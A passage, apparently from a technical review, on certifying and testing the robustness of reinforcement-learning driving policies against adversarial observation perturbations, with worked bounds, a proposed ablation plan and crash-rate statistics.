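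Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use a version of this method that also covers objectives that penalise variable returns. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a shift whose components add up to at most $\epsilon$ in size, the total variation between the two distributions of noisy observations is at most

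$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.05$ this is 0.08. If returns lie between 0 and 200, such an attack can lower the average by at most 16 points.

The certificate uses an average estimated from sample drives, so it subtracts a margin for sampling error. Li and colleagues use 99% confidence. For a plain average of returns between 0 and 200, their formula gives a margin of about 10 points with 1,000 drives and about 3 points with 10,000.

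They trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion for a simulated lunar lander, a pole on a cart and a machine that needs timely maintenance. Their risk setting is also called $\beta$ but is unrelated to the SR-MDP's trade-off coefficient. In the lunar lander task, the certified bounds rose as the setting went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The maintenance problem suggests why. A cautious policy repairs the machine early, so a slightly wrong reading seldom changes its decision, but an overcautious policy wastes money on repairs. Greater caution can thus lower even the guaranteed return, and a large trade-off coefficient in an SR-MDP may do the same.

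The certificate has a serious limitation for driving. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, whereas the SR-MDP's attacker can shift every observation in a drive. The 2021 method allows attacks throughout, but it limits the combined size of all the shifts. If an attacker may shift each of 15 numbers by 0.05 at each of 200 steps, the combined size can reach $0.05\sqrt{3000}\approx2.7$. Noise large enough to mask shifts of that combined size would be dozens of times larger than any single shift, and the car could hardly drive. For now, certificates suit brief or very small errors, and they apply to the policy with added noise, not to the original one.

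### A stronger test plan

The most useful experiment would test $\beta=0$, 0.1, 1 and 10, each with the mask on and off. For each nonzero $\beta$, $\alpha$ should be set so that $\alpha\beta=0.005$, to keep the critics stable at $\gamma=0.99$. With five seeds per setting, this makes 40 training runs. At 400 episodes per run and at most 200 steps per episode, they would need up to 3.2 million steps in total, not much more than the 2 million that Andam and colleagues used to train a single simulated robot.

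| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Mask on or off, same $\beta$ | The mask's share of the crash prevention |
| $\beta=0$ or higher, mask on in both | The benefit of the adversarial term |
| SAC and OARL with the same mask | The advantage of the SR-MDP's training over older methods |
| Finished policy with the mask switched off | How far the policy has come to depend on the mask |
| Mask using true or shifted distances | Attacks that get through by deceiving the mask |

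A run with $\beta=0$ needs careful interpretation, because the group's earlier algorithm failed to learn at all without its constraint terms. Comparing the run with masked SAC would show whether a poor result came from the missing robustness term or from too little exploration.

Every finished policy should then be tested with new attackers trained against it while it stays fixed. These should include the search on raw scores, a search without gradients, an adversary that plans ahead to lower the return, and one that plans ahead to cause crashes, as in IGCARL and CARRL. Each attacker should run at several strengths, with the mask in place. Separate tests should change the dynamics, for example by making the vehicle ahead brake harder than the mask assumes.

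Thousands of attackers per policy may not be necessary. In one experiment by Andam and colleagues, trying 56 randomly chosen settings produced an attack nearly as strong as the best from a grid of 432. Judging by the computing time they list for their constrained methods, each of their planning attackers took about half an hour of processor time. At that rate, 56 attackers for each of 40 policies would take roughly 1,000 CPU-hours, although a traffic simulator may be slower than a simulated robot.

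The results should list nominal return, return under attack, and safety violations separately. Violations should include crashes, time spent below the minimum distance, and the number of times the mask removed the policy's preferred action. A single combined score can hide a bad result on one of these measures. At high density, for example, OARL drove fast but crashed often.

Each quantity also needs a figure for the worst seed. The SR-MDP's average of 175 at normal density under attack could mean that all five policies slowed down a little, or that four stayed at 182 and one dropped to 149. The difference matters because a manufacturer would install only one policy. If each training run has a one-in-five chance of producing a bad driver, the chance that no bad driver appears is about a third with five runs and about 11% with ten.

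A tester needs about 30,000 crash-free drives to show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less than once in 10,000 drives. An attacker that looks for crashes can expose a dangerous policy much sooner, so it makes sense to run the attacks first and the long test only on the policies that survive them.
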